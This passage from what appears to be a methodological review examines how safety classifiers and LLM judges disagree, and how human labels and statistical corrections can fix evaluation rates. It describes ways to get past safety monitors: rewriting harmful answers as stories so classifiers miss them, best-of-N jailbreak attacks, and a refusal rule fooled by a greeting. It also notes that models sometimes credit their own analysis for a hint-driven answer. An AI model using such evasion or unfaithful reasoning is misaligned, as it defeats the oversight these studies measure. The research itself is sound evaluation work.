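Young traces much of the disagreement to what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and also concludes B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because they match the reference to the professor. Sonnet tends to reject it because the reasoning presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis. In Young's terms, the hint is mentioned but is not "load-bearing", because the argument for B would still hold without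 it.

Both definitions are reasonable for different purposes. If someone reads the reasoning to spot outside influences, a mention may be enough, because it shows where to look. Claiming that the reasoning explains the answer requires the stricter definition. All the models in these cases had switched to the hinted answer, so a model that mentions the professor but then credits its own analysis may be giving a poor account of why it chose B.

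A stronger judge could not decide between these definitions. It would be more useful to ask every evaluator separately whether the reasoning mentions the hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. If two evaluators still disagree on the first question, at least one has probably made a mistake. Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range works well for evaluators that share a definition, but when the definitions differ, two clearly labelled figures are more informative.

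Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 722 cases where the pipeline did not, including 297 with metadata hints. Different definitions don't fully explain this gap. Presenting a hint as a reason normally requires mentioning it, so a perfect classifier for mentions should have found nearly everything that Sonnet found. In one example, a model wrote that an answer fitted the "expected format". Sonnet counted this as an indirect reference to the metadata, but none of the text patterns matched it.

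Truncation may also have contributed. The pipeline's three language models received at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they could have missed a later reference. Truncation would have lowered the pipeline's rate, so it cannot explain why the pipeline usually found more acknowledgements than Sonnet. The study has no human labels, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 722 cases were mistakes or which classifier made them.

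### How the ranking changed

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the pipeline as the classifier and seventh with Sonnet. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90), where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Seed-1.6-Flash came last with both classifiers, so the overall ranking was more stable than the middle ranks.

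Evaluators with similar average rates can still rank models differently. The text patterns' overall rate was 4.7 points from Sonnet's and 8.2 points from the pipeline's. But in the published rates for each model, the text patterns had a rank correlation of 0.63 with Sonnet and 0.99 with the pipeline. The pipeline starts with those same patterns and so inherits most of their ranking, which is why evaluators that share a component are a poor check on each other.

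Two evaluators can rank models in opposite orders even if each evaluator treats every model alike. Suppose two models behave identically on each type of hint, but 80% of model A's cases involve sycophancy hints and 20% involve grader hints, while model B has the opposite mix. With the pooled rates in the table, the pipeline gives A 94% and B 84%, while Sonnet gives A 59% and B 73%.

Here, the whole reversal comes from the mix of cases. Something similar may have happened in Young's data, because each model's rate covers only the cases where a hint changed its answer, and different hints may work on different models. Comparing the models separately for each type of hint would remove this effect. Any remaining reversal would have to come from differences in how the models write or how the classifiers respond to them.

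### Disagreement between safety classifiers

Beyer and colleagues compared two common safety classifiers on 5,269,564 answers from 25 models. The HarmBench classifier gives a yes or no. The StrongREJECT classifier comes from a benchmark with a stricter definition of a harmful answer, and the researchers counted its scores above 0.5 as harmful.

StrongREJECT's classifier consistently gave lower rates, as expected from its definition. But the size of the gap varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% across methods of eliciting harmful answers. It varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so subtracting a fixed number would not convert one classifier's results into the other's.

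The study may have widened some of these gaps by collecting many answers to each harmful request and counting the request as a success if the classifier flagged any of them. Under this rule, small differences between classifiers on single answers can become large differences in the reported success rate. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of answers would wrongly count about 63% of requests as successes if each request had 100 independent answers.

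Beyer and colleagues argue that when the two classifiers disagree, at least one must also disagree with human judgement. This is true for any single definition, but people following StrongREJECT's stricter definition might label some answers differently from people following HarmBench's, so each classifier could be right by its own definition. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from different definitions and how much from mistakes.

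Another case in the same paper points more clearly to evaluator mistakes. Beyer and colleagues re-examined published results for two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a significant difference (p-value about 0.004). With human review, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p-value about 0.38). The judge had understated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by about 4.5, which accounted for most of o1's apparent lead.

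String-matching rules can disagree with judges even more. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared such a rule with three judge models in PandaBench, a safety benchmark covering 49 models. Kappa between the rule and the judges ranged from 0.071 to 0.126, and the rule classified a much higher share of answers as harmful than the judges did.

Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "harmful". The rule counted an answer as harmful unless it began with one of a list of phrases, most of them typical of refusals. The judges scored answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as harmful. The rule could therefore count a vague or incomplete answer as harmful when the judges would not. The rule also had obvious flaws. Its list included "Hello!", so an answer that opened with a greeting and then gave dangerous instructions would count as a refusal.

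GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 used the same prompt as judges but agreed only moderately. GPT-4o was the strictest, especially on topics such as expert advice. Agreement was higher for sexual content and harassment than for malware and economic harm. Shen and colleagues suggest that safety guidelines may be clearer for some topics than others. If so, a more precise prompt for malware could reduce the disagreement more than a stronger judge would.

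### Sensitivity to style

Some evaluators change their verdict when only the writing style changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story. Human labels for the new versions matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting left the harmful content essentially intact.

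Rewriting answers as stories made three of the classifiers miss more harmful answers. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. It fell from 4% to 2% for LLaMA Guard.

These error rates also determine what share of all 100 answers each classifier would report as harmful:

| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
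| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

The correct figure is about 50% in every column. HarmBench's classifier and LLaMA Guard differ by one point on the original answers. They differ by 19 points on the stories, because one reports fewer harmful answers and the other more. Testing both classifiers only on ordinary answers would not have revealed this difference.

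HarmBench's 48% on the news reports is close to the correct figure only because its 12 missed harmful answers and 10 false alarms nearly cancel out. Each version has only 50 harmful answers, so a change of 0.02 is a single answer. The increase of 12 answers for HarmBench's classifier is unlikely to be chance, but WildGuard's increase is only five.

Style matters most when it changes along with the model or prompt being compared. Suppose a study compares a plain system prompt with one that asks for vivid, narrative answers. Even if both produce equally harmful content, HarmBench's classifier might make the model look much safer under the narrative prompt. A better classifier would fix this, as would converting all the answers to one style before scoring, provided the conversion kept the harmful details.

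### When errors preserve the order

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that shows when an imperfect evaluator can still rank models correctly. Let *α* be the true rate of the behaviour, *h* the share of true cases that the evaluator catches, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. On average:

measured rate = *hα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

If *h* and *f* are the same for models A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

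measured difference = (*h* − *f*) × (true difference)

If an evaluator catches a share *h* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, it puts A and B in the correct order as long as *h* is greater than *f*, but the measured gap between them shrinks. For example, if the true rates are 12% for A and 20% for B, *h* is 90% and *f* is 10%, the measured rates are 19.6% and 26%, so the gap falls from 8 percentage points to 6.4.

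Now suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 20% of A's other answers because A often discusses dangerous topics in a harmless way. A's measured rate rises to 28.4%, above B's. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms have a large effect because they can occur in nearly all of the answers, in this example 88% of A's, while missed cases can occur only in the other 12%.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of true cases and wrongly flags 16% of the rest for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Researchers therefore need both of the judge's error rates for each model, prompt or condition they compare.

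There is evidence that evaluators make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harmful content. They rarely mistook other models' safe responses for harmful ones.

### A ranking that survived three judges

The choice of judge affected the ranking much less in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of military planning. Models read a packet of documents about a fictional crisis and write a brief that states the problem, the constraints and the risks. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for ten such scenarios, and a judge checked each brief against them.

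The main judge was GPT-5.6. To test how much this choice mattered, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 the same grading prompt and had them grade 216 of the same briefs, which ten models had written.

| Judges | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 0.701 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 0.610 | 0.94 |
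| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 | 83.8% | 0.675 | 0.89 |

The judges disagreed on 15% to 20% of individual requirements but ranked the models in much the same order. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that the other two judges were more lenient than GPT-5.6 by a roughly constant amount, so the order changed little. GPT-5.6 and Claude agreed least often on individual requirements but had the highest rank correlation, so agreement on individual requirements is a poor predictor of agreement on rankings.

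The benchmark's design probably helped. All three judges applied the same written requirements, each with its own conditions for passing and failing, whereas Young's classifiers applied different definitions. The scores also average over many requirements, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. The models differed widely, with scores from 0.30 to 0.57 across the main set of sixteen, so small errors were less likely to change their order.

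A rank correlation of 0.89 still allows some models to change rank. Among ten models, it could mean that one moved three places and three other pairs of neighbours swapped. Models with neighbouring scores were not clearly separated, because the 95% intervals extended about 0.08 on either side of each score. These results are good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on the judge, but they don't show which judge's scores are right.

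### Testing for own-family preference

If a GPT judge gives GPT models the highest scores, it may be biased, or those models may really be the best. If it gives them higher scores than a Gemini judge does, it may simply be more lenient with everyone. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing the gap between two judges on one judge's own family with the gap on all other families:

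own-family excess = (own judge's score − other judge's score, for the judge's own family) − (the same difference, for all other families)

Suppose the GPT judge gives GPT models an average of 0.50 and the Gemini judge gives them 0.54. For all other models, the averages are 0.42 and 0.47. The GPT judge scores its own family 0.04 lower than the Gemini judge does and the other models 0.05 lower, so the excess is +0.01. The calculation removes any difference in general leniency between the judges, as well as real differences in quality between the families, because both judges grade the same briefs.

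| Judge | Compared with | Own-family excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | −0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 | +0.005 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | −0.026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | −0.029 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.026 |

A perfect brief scores 1, so the largest positive value, 0.005, is negligible. The negative values mean a judge was slightly harder on its own family relative to the other judge.

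The test can't detect a preference for the same family that both judges share, because it cancels out and the excess is zero. One judge's bias can also affect the other's result. If Claude Opus 5 favoured Claude models, its higher scores for them would make GPT-5.6 appear stricter on "other families" and so seem to favour its own. With only ten models, each family's result depends on very few of them.

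MA-Bench showed no clear preference, but this may not hold for other tasks. A judge that checks whether a brief names a particular risk has less room for favouritism than one that decides which of two essays is better. Researchers who use a broad quality score should repeat the test on their own data. They can reuse their existing model outputs and need only a second judge's scores.

### Repeated runs and changed versions

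Running the same judge again shows how much its verdicts vary by chance, but usually doesn't reveal systematic errors, because those errors repeat. A string-matching rule gives identical labels every time, even if it is poorly defined. Im's judge on tau2-bench also repeated its own verdict almost every time.

On MA-Bench, replacing the judge changed agreement with planning experts much more than rerunning the same judge did. The experts had graded a sample of the requirements that the judges graded. GPT-5.6's kappa with the experts' majority verdict was 0.54, and a repeat run changed it by 0.004. Kappa was 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5. Rerunning only GPT-5.6 would not have revealed these differences between judges.

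A second evaluator is most informative if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first, so a judge from another developer is a better choice than a smaller model from the same family. Both judges should receive the same written definition so that only the judge changes. A second set of labels is often inexpensive. For example, Young's Sonnet labels for all 10,276 cases cost $48.99.

An update to a judge should count as a change of evaluator, even if the product name stays the same. If researchers score model A in March and model B in June, and the provider updates the judge in May, the difference between the two rates includes any difference between the two judge versions. Recording the exact version, as Young did for Claude Sonnet 4, lets readers see that the judge changed but doesn't correct for it.

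The safest solution is to save all the model outputs and score them again with a single version of the evaluator. If that is too expensive, researchers can rescore a few hundred of the March outputs with the new version. The sample should include outputs from every model and condition in the comparison, because an update may change the scores of some much more than others.

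## Checking the evaluator against human labels

When two evaluators disagree about an output, their scores alone don't show which one is wrong. Researchers need people to read a sample of the outputs in full and label them using a written definition of the behaviour. Comparing these labels with the scores shows how often each evaluator misses the behaviour or reports it when it is absent. Researchers can often use these error rates to correct the reported rate of the behaviour.

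### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should include outputs from every model and condition in the comparison, because an evaluator may be accurate on some and not on others. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, balanced its sample of 3,000 outputs across models, languages and types of harm. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled the outputs using guidelines that matched the judge's prompt, so the annotators and the judge applied the same definition.

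Labellers should not know which model wrote an output or how the evaluator scored it, because either could influence them. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a multilingual jailbreak study, hid the source of each output and shuffled outputs from different models together before two people labelled each example. When it isn't practical to label everything twice, a second person can label a subset. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the evaluator's, which was enough to measure how far the experts agreed.

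A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare behaviour, so some studies sample by the judge's verdict instead. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 100 outputs the judge had classified as unsafe and 100 it had classified as safe. They agreed with 99 of the "unsafe" verdicts and 87 of the "safe" ones, or 93% overall.

This kind of sample can overstate how much harmful text the judge catches. Within the sample, the judge caught 99 of 112 harmful outputs, or 88%. But if it calls only 10% of all outputs unsafe, the harmful outputs it catches make up 9.9% of the total (99% of 10%), and those it misses make up 11.7% (13% of 90%). In that case 21.6% of all outputs are harmful, more than twice the reported 10%, and the judge catches only 46% of them. Researchers who sample by verdict therefore have to weight the results by how common each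 verdict is in the full set.

### The correction formula

The correction reverses Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the measured rate. In the usual terms, the share of true cases that an evaluator catches is its sensitivity (Se), and the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged is its specificity (Sp). If *p* is the true rate, the observed rate *q* is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

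*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

*q* = (Se + Sp − 1) × *p* + (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs show the behaviour, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It catches 45 of the 50 but also flags 95 of the other 950, so it reports 14% when the true rate is 5%. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05. The same judge would understate a rate above 50%, because missed cases would then outnumber false alarms.

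The formula doesn't help when the judge flags nothing, because if specificity is 100% and *q* is zero, the corrected rate is zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although by one measure it recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A reader could not have put any upper limit on the true rate from the judge's 0% alone.

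### Errors that differ between conditions

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 5%, and the judge has the same sensitivity on both but a different specificity.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Judge's reported rate | 9.25% | 18.75% |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity of 90% | −0.9% | 10.9% |
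| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 5% | 5% |

Correcting with the pooled specificity widens the false gap from 9.5 points to 11.9, because the formula divides the gap by 0.8. The negative rate shows that something is wrong, but software that replaces negative values with zero would hide this.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If Se and Sp are the judge's true values for a model, and Se′ and Sp′ are the values used in the correction, then:

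error in corrected rate = [*p* × (Se − Se′) − (1 − *p*) × (Sp − Sp′)]/(Se′ + Sp′ − 1)

At a true rate of 5%, a mistake in the specificity therefore matters 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity.

Fiedler also shows the problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions. A judge then read their reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key took the place of human labels, so the true difference was known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

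| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it wrongly accepted more than 60% of each model's incorrect answers. Correcting each model's score separately removed the confident wrong conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) for every model. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

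A shared correction can produce a misleading difference between two models even when their values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant, and their true accuracies were almost equal. Yet after the shared correction, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 8.9 points lower than the other model's, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero.

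### How many labels the correction needs

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty widens the interval around the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give this approximation for *n* outputs scored by the judge, *m*₁ human-labelled outputs with the behaviour and *m*₀ without it:

variance of corrected rate = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

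Scoring more outputs with the judge reduces only the first term, and reducing the other two requires more human labels. A weak judge makes all three terms larger because it makes the denominator small.

In the earlier example, the judge reports 14% on 1,000 outputs and the true rate is 5%. Suppose people label another 200 outputs.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 14% | ±2.2 points |
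| Corrected, if Se and Sp were known exactly | 5% | ±2.7 points |
| Corrected, with Se and Sp estimated from 100 labels each | 5% | ±7.5 points |
| Human labels on 200 random outputs, without the judge | 5% | ±3.0 points |

The interval from the judge's scores alone is the narrowest, but it excludes the true rate. Ignoring the judge and counting the behaviour in 200 random outputs gives a much more precise estimate than using the 200 labels to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judge scores. At a true rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough to make the corrected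 estimate more precise than human labels alone.

Researchers can also calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for both error rates and applied the correction again. They also assumed that the same error rates applied to pairs of human reviews, although the labelled sample contained no such pairs. They acknowledge that this assumption is untested, and an interval calculated this way does not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

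### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels and judge scores differently. It starts with the rate that people found in a random sample, then uses the judge to check whether the sample was typical:

estimate = human rate in sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find the behaviour in 5% of the 200 labelled outputs. The judge flags 16% of those 200 but only 14% of the other 1,000, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many cases. With *λ* = 1, the estimate falls to 3%. A refined version, PPI++, sets *λ* to the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.26 here and gives 4.5%. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

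*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more precise than the correction formula for yes/no labels. In the example, its margin of error would be about ±2.7 points, compared with ±3.0 for human labels alone. This improvement is modest, equivalent to adding about 50 human labels. It would be larger with a more accurate judge or a more common behaviour.

Researchers have to draw the labelled sample at random from the outputs that the rate describes. If they instead reuse an old set in which half of the outputs show the behaviour, the human rate and the same judge's rate in that set are both 50%. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is then 50% + (14% − 50%) = 14%, so the method removes none of the judge's error. The correction formula would still give 5%, because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues prefer the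 formula for this reason, but it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

For comparing models, it is usually better to label a fresh random sample from each one and use prediction-powered inference, which was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. But in the biology comparison it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that just missed the true lead of 4.8. When the judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, regardless of which method gives the most attractive number.

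### Judges tested on jailbreak outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges recognise successful jailbreaks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The simplest attack sent each request unchanged. Another, best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the spelling. StrongREJECT's classifier scored the outputs, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful.

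The study has 6,642 human labels (its list of contributions gives 6,442, but the two batches add up to the higher number). Labellers rated outputs from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The classifier had flagged all of the outputs, but only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, so the counts are more reliable.

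Four other judges then classified 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On requests sent unchanged, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for outputs from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The pattern differed for other attacks, so a judge's accuracy on one attack or model poorly predicted its accuracy on another.

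Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output above a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. For the judge JailJudge on Llama's outputs, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

These results apply to outputs that another classifier had already flagged, which are much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Suppose an attack produces 9,000 obvious refusals and 1,000 difficult outputs. A judge that gets every refusal right but only 55% of the difficult outputs is still 95.5% accurate overall. The near-chance results are therefore compatible with the high accuracy that earlier studies reported, but they are still worrying because an attack's reported success rate depends heavily on the difficult outputs.

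Using several judges did not solve the problem either. For some requests, the four judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found similar shared errors in a very different setting. It compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text, on 5,003 ratings of essays, conversations and other material. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

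Some statistical methods estimate each judge's reliability without human labels. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give more weight to judges that distinguish clearly between models, which brought rankings closer to human preferences. But they caution that their reliability score is relative to the ranking the method learns, and does not measure whether a judge is objectively correct.

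### What a correction by precision leaves out

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This is plausible because an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, and 10,000 attempts give the judge many chances to flag a harmless output by mistake.

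The correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed cases. Precision equals Se × *p*/*q*, so multiplying it by the observed rate *q* gives:

*q* × (Se × *p*/*q*) = Se × *p*

In the 1,000-output example, the judge flags 140 outputs, of which 45 are harmful. Its precision is 32%, and the corrected rate is 4.5% instead of the true 5%. If a second attack had the same true rate but the judge caught only half of its harmful outputs, the corrected rate would be 2.5%, and the second attack would look much less effective than the first. The study cannot rule out such differences in detection between attacks, because people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged.

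The researchers avoided those outputs because most are refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget while revealing few errors. But even a small random sample would give an upper bound on the share of harmful outputs missed. If people read 300 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, the true share is probably no more than about 1%. In the example, this would add at most 0.9 points to the 4.5%. This bound would be much less useful for best-of-N, because 1% of 10,000 attempts is still 100 harmful outputs for a single request.

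The correction also mixes two units, because the success rate is measured per request and precision per output. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful, a request with one flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged outputs and independent errors, the chance is 92% (1 − 0.78¹⁰), so multiplying the success rate by 22% would make it far too low. This is why the study recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request. However, a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request will often wrongly flag similar answers, so the real chance is probably below 92%. Having people check all the flagged outputs for a sample of requests would be more reliable.

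### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people decided whether each sampled response broke a particular rule. Individual labels matched the benchmark's model-generated label 72.6% of the time, and the majority label matched it for 82.7% of responses. If a response has no single true label, the meaning of a judge's sensitivity and specificity is unclear.

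Some disagreement is human error, which can seriously distort the correction. Suppose a judge is perfect, the true rate is 5%, and one person labels the outputs but gets a random 5% of them wrong. Of 1,000 outputs, that person correctly labels about 47.5 as harmful and wrongly labels another 47.5 as harmful. The judge flags only half of these 95, so its sensitivity appears to be 50%, and the correction changes its accurate estimate of 5% to 9.5%. If the labels came from the majority vote of three people who each made independent errors at the same 5% rate, the corrected rate would be about 5.7%.

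Adding labellers does not resolve disagreements that arise because people have different standards. Lee and colleagues assume that a protocol fixed in advance resolves them. The rate then has a definite meaning, such as the share of outputs that most members of a panel would call harmful under a written definition. One could instead report the average share of labellers who would call an output harmful. The two can differ greatly. If 40% of labellers would call each output harmful, the majority-based rate is zero and the average is 40%.

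How a study handles ambiguous cases can also change which judge looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined tasks where more than one rating of the same item could be correct. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. Researchers can tell an ambiguous output from a careless label if labellers may mark every rating they find acceptable.

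A judge's errors can skew results even when it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another, which is often said to be enough. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa on one set of labels was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert and 0.54 between the two experts. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that judges agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another on 80 safety examples. Such results suggest that the labelling task is difficult, but they don't rule out skewed results, because a judge's errors may nearly all go in one direction while human errors may go in both. In the sample of 200 outputs from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 13 of the judge's 14 errors were harmful outputs that it had called safe.

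A result from Rao and Callison-Burch shows how weak this test can be. On a set of answers to questions from Reddit, individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 55.4% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time. A judge could therefore pass the test without assessing the answers.

Researchers learn more by checking whether the conclusion depends on whose labels they use. Rao and Callison-Burch report results separately for items on which the raters were unanimous and items on which they split. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares its judge with the final agreed labels and with each annotator's labels alone. Researchers can apply the correction with each of these sets of labels. If model A has a higher corrected rate than model B with every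 annotator's labels, the ranking doesn't depend on settling the annotators' disagreements. If the order changes, the researchers have to say which definition of the behaviour their ranking uses.

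## Designing a check across all three choices

Human labels show how accurate an evaluator is on the outputs that people read, but not whether the conclusion would change with a longer output limit, a different scale or another evaluator. Researchers can test this with a robustness check that repeats the measurement with every combination of the reasonable options. They usually need to generate the outputs only once.

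### The steps

Suppose the claim is that model B complies with harmful requests more often than model A.

1. State the claim and the result that would overturn it. Here, that could be any specification in which A's rate is clearly higher than B's.
2. List the defensible output limits, scales, thresholds and evaluators before seeing any results.
3. Generate the outputs once, save them and leave them unchanged.
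4. Score the saved outputs with every combination on the list.
5. Compare the two models on the same prompts under each combination.
6. Report every combination, including any that failed to produce usable scores.

An option is defensible if it is a reasonable way to answer the question the claim is about. For a claim about complete answers, a limit that cuts off 60% of outputs is not defensible, however common it is in earlier work. An awkward result doesn't make a strict evaluator indefensible, so the options have to be listed before the results are known. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can still bias a check like this by selectively adding or omitting options, and proposes collecting the options from many people. If the full list is too long to run, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend choosing the most important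 combinations and registering them in advance.

A list of options written by a single language model will probably miss some. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 AI agents independently analysed the same financial data. They explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and each model family consistently favoured certain methods. In their main procedure, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the options and another reject the invalid ones before any estimate was calculated.

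*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports a similar precaution with the judge. The developers wrote the judge's prompt and computed a hash of it (a digital fingerprint that changes if the text does) before the replies to be scored were generated.

When two evaluators score the same fixed outputs, any difference between their scores comes from the scoring. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) used this approach on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses in eleven language versions of a benchmark, giving a judge from another model family the same inputs as the original judge. The two judges agreed on 94.5% of 15,444 judgements, and the overall success rates differed by 1.0 point.

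### What the check costs

With 500 prompts and two models, researchers need 1,000 generations. If they score each output at three prefix lengths, on three scales and with three evaluators, they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 specifications and need 27,000 judgements. If the model adapts to its limit, they need to generate separate outputs at each length, which takes 3,000 generations. Trying several thresholds adds no judgements.

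A string-matching rule that returns only yes or no can't give a score from 0 to 100. If one of the three evaluators is such a rule, each prefix length has seven valid combinations of evaluator and scale (two judges on three scales, plus the rule), for a total of 21 specifications. Only 18,000 of the 21,000 judgements need a call to a model. Young paid about half a cent per label for Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on hints, and at that price the 18,000 calls would cost about $86.

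When texts are longer or judges cost more, researchers can run every combination on fewer prompts. A pilot with 100 prompts and all 27 specifications needs 5,400 judgements. It won't measure small differences precisely, but it can show which choices are worth spending more to study.

### Why changing one choice at a time can mislead

Many robustness checks start from a baseline, change one setting, change it back, and then change another. Suppose B's compliance rate minus A's is as follows, in percentage points:

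| | Baseline judge | Other judge |
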